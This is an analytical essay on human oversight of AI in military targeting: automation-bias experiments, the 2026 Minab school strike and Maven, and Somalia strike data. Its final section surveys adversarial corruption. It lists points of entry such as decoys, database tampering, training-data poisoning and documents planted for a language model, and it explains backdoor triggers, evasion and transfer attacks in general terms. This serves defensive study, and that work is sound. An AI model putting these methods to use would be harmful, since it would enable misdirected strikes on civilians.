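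### Automation bias and justified reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a clinic that software has labelled a barracks. An error of omission is failing to act because the software gave no warning, for example by leaving an outdated record alone because no program flagged a change. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite having good reason to think it more reliable than one's own judgement.

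A reviewer who accepts a wrong output is not necessarily biased. Suppose a site is equally likely to be military or civilian, the software is right 99% of the time, the reviewer is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the software is right 11 times out of 12, so the reviewer has good reason to side with it, even in the cases where it is wrong. But a reviewer who always did so would be useless as a check, because they would never catch a software error.

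The reviewer does not have to act on the likelier answer, so the conflict is less severe than it looks. If the stakes call for 99% certainty before an attack, an 11 in 12 (92%) chance that the software is right is not enough. The disagreement is then a reason to get a new photograph or leave the site alone.

Better software can also make people worse at checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an upgrade halves the wrong records that get past the software, from 0.5 to 0.25 per 1,000 nominations. If reviewers trust the new version more and miss 30% of those records instead of 10%, wrong approvals rise from 0.05 to 0.075 per 1,000.

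### Experiments with AI advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on a military task. The researchers surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed ones, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and some features hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

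Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. People also switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time or hid more features.

These figures are weak evidence of bias, because a switch counts the same whether the advice was good or bad. Participants also got only 2.65 of 5 practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible.

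Kahn and colleagues separated good advice from bad. In May 2025 they ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to find the right answer themselves:

| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
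| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where the AI contradicted them | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed the AI when its advice was wrong, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow bad advice. They also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was, and switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested one. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain this but acknowledge they cannot prove it. Another difference is that the public took the survey three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI.

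As a rough guide, if a reviewer who has spotted an error goes back to the software's view in 8.3% of cases, the miss rate in the running example rises from 0.1 to about 0.17, and wrong approvals rise from 0.05 to 0.09. At the public's rate of 18.2%, wrong approvals rise to 0.13.

Reviewers in a real headquarters could do worse than the cadets. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas someone working through a ranked target list sees the software's answer first. About half of the recommendations the cadets received were also wrong by design, and Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that people would check a more reliable system less. The experiment could not test for errors of omission, which are the more likely problem when a record is outdated and no program has flagged it. But an experienced officer with a full target folder and colleagues to ask may do better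 than a cadet with ten seconds.

The high rate of algorithm aversion deserves as much attention as automation bias. In the running example, the two software checks reject 49.5 of the 50 wrong records. If people overruled a tenth of those rejections, about 5 civilian objects would go forward for attack. Automation bias could add at most 0.45, because the software passes only 0.5 wrong records. The importance of algorithm aversion therefore depends on whether anyone can overrule a rejection, as US commanders can.

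The value of human judgement changes when an attacker can corrupt the software's output. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, studied this in a simulation with no human participants. The simulated person keeps a running score of the software's performance, accepts its answer without forming a view when the score is above a threshold, and decides alone when it is below. An attacker could make the software's output wrong over ten tasks. The attacker succeeded more often when either the person's accuracy or the threshold for relying on the software was lower, and human accuracy mattered more than software accuracy.

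Part of that result follows from their assumptions. They treat human and software errors as independent and assume that the attack cannot fool the person. When the simulated person decides alone, the attacker can therefore succeed only if that person makes a mistake the attack did not cause. A decoy convincing enough to deceive both an analyst and a classifier would violate both assumptions.

### Patriot in 2003 and the Vincennes in 1988

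During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen in total. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the Patriot's automated tracking failed, and so did its identification friend or foe system, which distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid, and say the units' established practice was to default to the automated settings.

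Bias only partly explains the crews' decisions. If the track really had been a missile, waiting could have killed them, and their organisation had taught them to rely on the system. But their judgement was hardly an independent check, because someone who judges an aircraft from the same faulty tracking and identification data as the machine will tend to repeat its mistake. A current list of friendly flights from outside the system would have been a better check, provided the crews had time to consult it.

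The opposite happened in 1988, when the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own wrong judgement. Telling operators to trust the machine less might have helped the Patriot crews, but it would not have prevented this shootdown.

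### What tempo does to the miss rate

The simplest way to weaken a human check is to give reviewers more work than they can do. Suppose staff in the illustrative example have time to vet only half of the 1,000 nominations. The miss rate is 1 for the half they skip and the usual 0.1 for the rest, so the average is 0.55. If the checks are independent, wrong approvals rise from 0.05 to about 0.28.

The number of wrong approvals therefore grows faster than the number of nominations. If a staff can properly vet 500 nominations a day and waves the rest through, the results are:

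| Nominations per day | Share vetted | Average miss rate of vetting | Wrong approvals per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| 2,000 | 25% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 4,000 | 12.5% | 0.89 | 1.8 |

Doubling the list from 500 to 1,000 multiplies wrong approvals by 11. Beyond 1,000, vetting has little remaining effect, so wrong approvals grow roughly in proportion to the length of the list.

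The number of wrong approvals also depends on which nominations staff skip. The half that looks most routine may well include old records of fixed buildings. If staff skip that half and it contains 80% of the wrong records, there will be 0.41 wrong approvals per 1,000 nominations. If they manage to skip the safest half, with 20% of the wrong records, there will be 0.14.

Skipping vetting increases wrong approvals by less when misses have common causes, because the review was already catching fewer errors. With a beta factor of 0.1 for shared misses, skipping half the vetting raises wrong approvals only from 0.54 to 0.72.

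Headquarters have fewer people for each target than they used to. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used the Maven Smart System with only 20 people and performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. During the war with Iran, Central Command reportedly relied on Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Many of those 2,000 people must have done work that software can do as well or better, but some of them would also have been in a position to notice a mistake.

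At the Council on Foreign Relations event *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, Jack Shanahan, a former director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that a three-star commander usually decides whether to strike a nominated target, and that for dynamic targets the whole process can take less than ten minutes. He worried that heavy pressure to find more and more targets could lead to "rubber-stamping". Steven Feldstein, also at the event, asked whether 70 seconds or a couple of minutes is enough for a meaningful review. For a fixed building, that depends mostly on what someone checked beforehand, since nobody can order and study a new satellite image in that time.

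### Lavender

The best-known dispute about review time concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that flags people in Gaza as suspected militants. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published claims by unnamed Israeli intelligence officers that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said Lavender was wrong about roughly 10% of the people it marked. The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

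If the officers' account is right, the review was too narrow as well as too short. Among 1,000 names, about 100 would be wrong. Even done perfectly, checking that each person is male would catch any women on the list but almost no men whom the system had mistaken for militants.

Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports of seconds-long reviews "likely incorrect". Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders had decided to require before a strike. Feldstein, who relied on the earlier reporting, still described the review period as "pretty quick". The two accounts are partly compatible, because commanders could have accepted low confidence and also allowed little time for review.

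The right remedy depends on which account is closer to the truth. Training can teach reviewers to question the software, but it won't change a rule that lets a strike go ahead on weak evidence. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about procedures that instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. These errors come from a decision high in the organisation, and an experiment on individual reviewers would not detect them.

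### Does a human decision make machine error acceptable?

Officials often answer concerns about AI in targeting by pointing out that people make the decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, confirmed that his command uses AI but noted that humans make the final decisions to strike. As an argument that the software's errors are acceptable, this needs four premises:

1. A person approves every strike.
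2. That person has the time and information to recognise the software's errors.
3. On recognising an error, that person will stop the strike.
4. The errors that still get through are few enough to tolerate.

Nothing public contradicts Cooper on the first premise, but US rules guarantee less than his statement suggests. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgement. Shanahan explained that it does not prohibit autonomous weapons but requires two senior reviews for weapons that select targets independently. Those reviews do not obviously apply to software that proposes targets to a person. In a June letter to the armed services committees, *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation said that federal law does not clearly restrict AI-enabled weapons from killing people without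 real human control.

The directive is also changing. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told senators in May that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to produce a new version within 90 days. A Senate committee then adopted an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly that would write the 2023 version into law, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told its reporters that the amendment was a step forward but might preserve "the appearance of human control" while the substance erodes. A supporter could reply that requiring approval at least gives investigators a named person to question,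 which is a real benefit, though it comes only after the strike.

A central issue in testimony to Congress on 16 September 2026 was whether the approver has enough time and information. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026) lists the witnesses as Feldstein, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that the witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. None of the witnesses represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing gave little sense of how either would respond.

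Approvers might not need to repeat the analysis, but to check the second premise they need evidence that comes from neither the record nor the software that read it. The West Point cadets resisted bad advice, but they had the evidence they needed on the screen. An approver whose folder contains only an outdated photograph would gain nothing from an extra hour with it. More time helps only if the approver can use it to get independent evidence.

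Shanahan's concern about rubber-stamping bears on the third premise. The experiments give some grounds for optimism, since participants rejected correct advice much more often than they followed wrong advice. However, disagreeing had no consequences for them, as they had no quota of targets to fill and no commander waiting for the list. Reviewers under these pressures may approve a doubtful record even if they don't trust the software.

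Defenders of the argument have a stronger case when they compare the remaining errors with those of people working without AI. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade happened without AI, and the crew of the Vincennes would have done better to rely on their ship's computer system. Demanding perfection of software while accepting human error would be inconsistent. But the comparison has to include the number of strikes. If AI halves the rate of wrong approvals and allows four times as many strikes, the total number of wrong approvals doubles. Defenders can reply that the law judges each attack separately, or that a faster campaign may end sooner and kill fewer people overall. The second reply is an empirical claim about a particular war, which a low error rate does not establish.

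Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions drive the outcome. If so, the person who approves a strike may take the blame for an error that only the developers could have prevented, and blaming that person will not make the next approval more accurate.

The premises about time and willingness can at least be tested. The Pentagon could add incorrect records that the software has already passed to a review run at the pace of a real campaign, and count how many the reviewers stop. Public accounts of Maven include no such figure. Without one, it is hard to tell from a person's approval of a strike how likely that person was to catch a mistake.

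## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the building and grounds of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). The case is unusually well documented for a recent strike, but most of what is known about the decisions behind it comes from unnamed officials. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), by Bloomberg reporters in the Los Angeles Times, gives the longest account.

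### From naval compound to school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base as a single compound, according to the news site SAN. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Bloomberg dates the completed walls and entrances to 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst reviewing possible targets in Iran noticed the changes and noted them in a tool that wasn't connected to MIDB, the database behind US target lists, so the target record didn't change. The Los Angeles Times reported in June that staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but none of them updated the database.

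Old imagery is only part of the explanation. The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery. If so, the pictures dated from about 2019, after the wall and play markings had appeared. They were newer than the military label and could already have shown a school. Someone who opened such a picture only to confirm which building the record referred to would have had no reason to ask what the building was for.

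### The last days of February

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack in the final days before the war, and that this order shortened the time for finalising targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The IRGC's navy was high on US Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System along with other candidates, and it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven reduced to minutes much of the work of preparing such lists, which had taken staff hours in earlier wars.

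Analysts had not finished updating the records by then. Aydogan (2026), summarising a CNN report for the Turkish agency Anadolu, writes that they updated mobile and higher-threat sites first, and that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. The Pentagon's target-development platform displayed warnings that some records needed rechecking. Three people told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of the three gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

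Central Command vetted targets before the war, according to the Los Angeles Times, and a former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the first day of a campaign. That vetting either did not cover the Minab site or did not find the school.

Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff looked at the site either. They map where civilians live and work near a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. SAN notes that the command later refilled a handful of the posts for the Iran campaign. The command had also decided not to involve the team in planning. The team's review was routine but not mandatory, and the investigation officials could not say whether it would have raised questions about the school.

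Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though Bloomberg could not establish why. Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but added that users often come to rely on such tools in ways the contracts do not describe.

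This is hard to reconcile with CNN's account, in which software did produce warnings and commanders set them aside. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in the platform where analysts develop targets but not in Maven, where other staff assembled the strike list. In that case, the people who trusted Maven may have taken the absence of a warning as reassurance.

### Who has said what

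| Event | Basis |
|---|---|
| The school had its own wall and entrance by 2016 or 2017 | Satellite images, some of them commercially available |
| An analyst's remark of 2019 stayed in an unlinked tool | Unnamed people, to Bloomberg; similar accounts in The New York Times and from CNN |
| Later reviews changed nothing | Unnamed people, to Bloomberg |
| Commanders set aside warnings about old data | Three unnamed sources, to CNN |
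| Maven cut list preparation from hours to minutes | Unnamed investigation officials, to Bloomberg |
| Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten to one | Unnamed people, to Bloomberg; former staff, to ProPublica |
| Staff expected Maven to flag old data | Unnamed investigation officials, to Bloomberg |
| The missiles were American | Weapons analysts who examined fragments; UN investigators; unnamed officials |

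Agreement between the news organisations is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may have spoken to some of the same people. The many outlets that repeated Bloomberg's findings add no evidence.

The casualty figures also differ by source. Iranian state media first reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. In November, Iranian officials put the total at 168 dead, including 123 children, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet relaying an Iranian one. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, and Bloomberg reported more than 150, including at least 123 children. UN experts first cited at least 165 schoolgirls killed, and later UN communications cited a total of at least 168 dead, according to Tehran Times' *UN special rapporteur describes Minab school attack as war crime*.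 Because 168 recurs as the total, early reports may have mistaken it for the number of children. The independent counts and Iran's latest figure agree fairly closely on 120 to 123 children. The US government has not confirmed any figure.

The Pentagon has not released its findings. An Air Force general from outside Central Command led the investigation, which went to the command for review in April. In October, Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Hegseth told a reporter on 20 October that the investigation was still going on and that the Pentagon would release it "when it's time", in an exchange posted by Rupar (2026). On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии*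 (2026), relaying The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not explained the cause of the strike. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, but the 30 days would not begin while officials describe the investigation as unfinished.

Outside investigators have been quicker. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It concluded that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target, as Article 57 requires, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The White House did not answer the finding in detail. Its spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to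 Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

### The events as a fault tree

If the unnamed officials are right, the tree looks like this:

```
The school is approved for attack as a naval building (AND)
├── The target record is wrong (AND)
│   ├── The building has become a school
│   ├── The 2019 remark stays in an unlinked tool
│   └── Later reviews leave the database unchanged
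└── No check stops the nomination (AND)
    ├── Commanders set aside the warnings about old data
    ├── Vetting and the last check do not find the school
    ├── No civilian-harm specialist reviews the site
    └── Maven does not flag the record
```

With only AND gates, the tree has a single minimal cut set of seven events, and preventing any one of them would have saved the school. This matches the investigation officials' description of many small decisions and missed opportunities. The tree is probably too optimistic, because a civilian-harm specialist could have reviewed the site and still missed the school. A more careful tree would put an OR gate under each check, so that the check fails if nobody carried it out or if it was carried out but missed the error.

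The checks in the lower branch had a common cause of failure because they all relied on the same outdated record. Central Command built the strike coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which relays reporting by The New York Times. Maven received the site with its old classification, and any lawyer or planner who opened the folder would have seen the site described as an IRGC facility. Like the circular check of coordinates before the Belgrade bombing, these steps could not expose the error.

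The deadline was a second shared cause, affecting the steps that could have gone beyond the record, such as ordering a new photograph or searching a public map. If the 2019 remark had reached MIDB, the deadline would probably have made no difference to this school, because military experts told Albergotti that a site identified as a school would have come off the list. Without the deadline, the record might well have stayed wrong, since several reviews in quieter years had not corrected it. The uncorrected record seems to be the deeper cause at Minab. The deadline probably mattered more for the list as a whole, because it determined how many old records went forward unexamined.

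Many of the warnings about old data may have concerned records that were still correct. Suppose, in the illustrative example of 1,000 nominated targets, that 500 records carry a warning, including all 30 outdated ones. Then 94% of the warnings concern records that are still correct. A commander under orders to hit 1,000 targets would not drop half of them on that basis, but rechecking them was also an option. At the earlier guess of half an hour per site, rechecking 500 sites would take 250 hours, or ten hours each for 25 people.

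The belief that Maven would catch old data caused a different problem. If staff in the same illustrative example count the software as one of the three checks, but it never looks for such errors, the expected number of wrong approvals is 0.5 instead of 0.05. This happens even though nothing has broken and each side has done its own job.

### The case against people and databases

Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign told Albergotti in March that the failure was human. They said analysts did not recognise changes in satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Software is good at both tasks, because it can compare images without fatigue and search far more documents than a targeting staff can read. A scan of Iranian business listings was enough to find the school.

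Later reporting strengthens this case in some ways. The error entered the database years before Maven became central to American operations. Human reviewers saw the building several times and did not change the record. If CNN's sources are right, software then flagged some records as old, and people overrode the warning. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

On this view, the remedy is more automation. Some targeting experts hope that software will automatically compare target records with sources such as Google Maps and that a person will review any mismatch. In June the Pentagon introduced a similar effort using AI agents, programs that carry out several steps on their own. Since the strike, Palantir has also added a function to Maven. According to a person familiar with the matter, it rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify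 the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The same person said it had already caught some anomalies.

Even if AI could have detected the school, it might not have prevented the strike. An analyst noticed the change in 2019, but the remark went into a tool that did not feed into the target database, so it made no difference. A program that recorded its finding in the same tool would not have helped either. Even a finding that reached the database would have needed someone to act on it, and commanders reportedly did not act on the warnings they had.

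The new tool has the same limitation if it rereads only the folder. If every document in the folder describes a naval facility, there is no inconsistency to find, so the tool would need access to the analysts' remarks, recent images or public sources. One unnamed person's statement that the tool has caught "some" anomalies doesn't establish its miss rate or false-alarm rate. The statement is evidence against any claim that rechecking the records was technically infeasible in February, although a tool built after a disaster may be best at catching the same kind of error.

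### The case against speed

On the other reading, outdated records are a hazard armed forces have always faced, and the way US forces used AI took away the chance to catch this one. A staff preparing a target list by hand can include only as many sites as it has time to handle, and people who spend hours on a list may notice a site that looks odd. Maven made it possible to prepare a much longer list in minutes, while the capacity for checking stayed the same or shrank. Without Maven, a low-priority fixed site like Minab might not have reached the first day's list.

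The investigation officials cited by Bloomberg support much of this. They named overreliance on AI as one of the conditions for the error, along with compressed planning, intelligence gaps and the staff cuts. Some users apparently checked less because they thought the machine was doing it, a form of automation bias. Even in the article that blames people, Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, warned of "short-circuiting critical human review". Albergotti concedes that automation could produce deadly errors at scale because it allows more strikes.

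The strongest reply is that the pressure came from the White House. An order for an overwhelming first day could also have rushed a staff working with spreadsheets and telephones. Bloomberg describes the work Maven shortened as preparing lists of proposed targets, including judging how they fit the operation's objectives. That resembles target validation rather than vetting. If Maven shortened only that work, staff had fewer chances to notice the school by accident but did not lose a check designed to find it.

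Maven saved hours that could have gone into vetting. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they did, and the command left its civilian-harm team out of the planning. Commanders and officials made that choice, but software that makes a long target list easy to produce also makes the choice more tempting.

The two readings are partly about different questions. The evidence for human and database failure explains well how the record came to be wrong and stayed wrong. It is a much weaker defence of how AI was used in February 2026, and the article that made the case most forcefully appeared before CNN and Bloomberg reported on the warnings and the reliance on Maven. The argument about speed explains why a known kind of error might get through, but nobody has shown publicly that a slower process would have stopped this one.

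### Evidence that would separate them

The most useful evidence is probably the software's log for the Minab record. It could show who opened the record in February, for how long, whether a warning appeared, and who dismissed it. If an officer read the warning and approved the target anyway, that would point towards a failure of command. If the record passed through Maven with no warning and only a few seconds of attention, that would support the argument from speed.

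Older war plans for Iran would also help show whether Maven's ranking and pace explain why the Minab site was on the target list. They cannot if planners had already put the site on a first-day list before they had Maven, but they probably do if it appeared only once Maven made it possible to include 1,000 targets. Training material might show why staff expected the software to flag old data, and whether Palantir or the Pentagon had told them it would.

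Independent testers could directly test the claim that AI would have caught the error. They could run the new tool on the target records as they stood on 27 February, including Minab and others now known to be wrong, without telling its developers which records were wrong. They would have to count false alarms as well as errors found, because a tool that flagged Minab along with 900 correct records would have given a hurried staff little help.

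Testers would also need to know how many other records were wrong. If the school was the only target wrongly approved among the first 1,000, the error rate was 0.1%, about the same as the rate John Hamre gave Congress after Belgrade. But the school error came to light because so many children died, and a strike on an empty warehouse based on an equally old record might never have been reported.

### Somalia before and after Maven

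*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an article for the monitoring group Airwars, bears on whether AI makes targeting safer in general. It compares alleged US strikes in Somalia over two two-year periods, before and after December 2017, when, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, US forces introduced Maven's image-recognition software there. The study could not compare strikes with and without AI because the US military keeps secret which strikes used the software.

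Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures from the version that The Intercept published:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher rate of 0.52 per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. With numbers this small, and treating each strike as independent, a gap of that size would appear about a quarter of the time even if the underlying share had not changed.

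Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and contractors took on a larger role. Looser rules alone could have produced more strikes and more harm per strike. Because the rules changed so close to Maven's arrival, comparing dates can't separate their effects from Maven's.

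The counting also changed. Airwars (2020) took over monitoring of Somalia in spring 2019, during the second period, and then raised its totals after a nine-month review. Much of the earlier information came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*. The review went back to 2007, which should reduce the inconsistency, but recent strikes are often easier to document than old ones. Official figures are no more reliable. The Intercept (2020) reported that in February 2020 US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade.

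Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but does not claim that Maven caused the increase. That is fair, though these data could hardly have shown a reduction if there had been one. They do fit the argument from speed, which holds that a large change in the number of strikes matters more than a small change in harm per strike. The software was also very different then from the system of 2026. It detected objects in drone video, and Manson reports that the first models were less than 30% accurate in new terrain under uncertain conditions.

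Shabibi describes one strike in which Maven's role is known, during the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, told the broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but somebody still had to establish who was in it.

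### A record that nobody tampered with

Nothing in the published accounts of Minab suggests that Iran deceived American sensors or altered American data. The closest thing to an accusation is in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, where the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand said that the school served children of the IRGC navy and that its location used civilians as shields. Amnesty International, which called the strike unlawful, also wants Iran to move civilians away from military sites where feasible. Both points concern the school's location and don't imply that anyone disguised it. A wall, a separate entrance and a painted playground made it easier to recognise.

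The record became wrong because nobody updated the database after the building changed. It stayed wrong for about nine years, and for more than six of those years an American system contained a remark that could have led someone to correct it. A search for tampering would have found nothing, because the record came from the right agency and nobody had altered it. Someone had to compare the record with the building as it stood in 2026 to find the error.

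## How an adversary can corrupt the inputs

Adversarial corruption is an enemy's deliberate alteration of a targeting system's inputs or training data. It can produce the same kind of error as the one in the target record for Minab, which became wrong without Iran's involvement. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter on testing AI for the US Air Force, uses the wider term "AI corruption", which also covers accidents such as fog or a hardware fault. Deliberate and accidental errors can look identical on a screen, but an adversary can choose which buildings to hide.

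An adversary may want to cause different kinds of mistakes. A net can make a real launcher look harmless, and a dummy launcher can draw a missile. Neither necessarily endangers civilians. Corruption leads to a wrong approval when it causes a civilian object to be labelled as military. That could happen by accident, if software mistakes a farm lorry parked among dummy launchers for another launcher, or on purpose, if someone wants the attacker to hit a clinic and take the blame.

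### Six points of entry

An enemy can interfere at six points between a site and a strike list:

| Point of entry | What the enemy changes | Access needed | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene | What sensors detect, through decoys or camouflage | Only the ground where the objects stand | A different kind of sensor, or watching for several days |
| The signal | The position or identity that a ship or aircraft broadcasts | A transmitter, or a way into the network that collects the broadcasts | A radar track or photograph of the object itself |
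| The open record | Web pages, accounts, images and maps | An internet connection | A person on the spot, or tracing each item to its origin |
| The stored record | An entry in a target or no-strike database | A way into the network, or an insider | A protected older copy, or a fresh look at the site |
| The training data | What a model learned | A way to place material where developers collect it | A test that includes the planted pattern, or a check that does not use the model |
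| The text a language model reads | The model's summary or ranking | A way to get a document into its reading | A person who reads the original |

The first three need no access to the attacker's systems. A good decoy can also get past all three checks in the illustrative fault tree, because the image classifier, the fused sensors and the human reviewer may all be looking at the same dummy. Poisoning the classifier directly affects only one check.

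Nathaniel Bastian manages a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, that tests military AI against attack. He told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that the weak points include the surroundings, the sensors and the data links as well as the model, and that work on the subject had been "overly focused on the model".

### The vocabulary of NIST

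The standard terms come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A threat model is a description of what an adversary wants, knows and can change.

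Evasion means altering the input to a finished model so that it gives a wrong answer. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker alters the training data or the model itself. A backdoor attack usually combines the two. The attacker teaches the model to respond to a trigger, such as a particular mark or phrase, and later presents the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor.

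NIST calls it an integrity violation when an attacker makes a system give a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing. This kind of attack leads most directly to a wrong approval. Attackers may also aim at availability, so that users cannot get timely and reliable service. A targeting staff that loses a checking tool an hour before a deadline may go ahead without it. Privacy attacks extract information about the model or its training data, which can help an attacker prepare an evasion attack. Brian Sadler, a scientist at the Army Research Laboratory, told Breaking Defense in an older article, "If I know your data, I can create ways to fake out your system".

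The taxonomy also classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker may only be able to submit inputs and see the model's answers. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. An enemy should not be able to query a classified image classifier, though it can learn something from which decoys the other side bombs. An attacker can also use transfer, which means building a substitute model, finding inputs that fool it, and trying them on the real one. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between categories.

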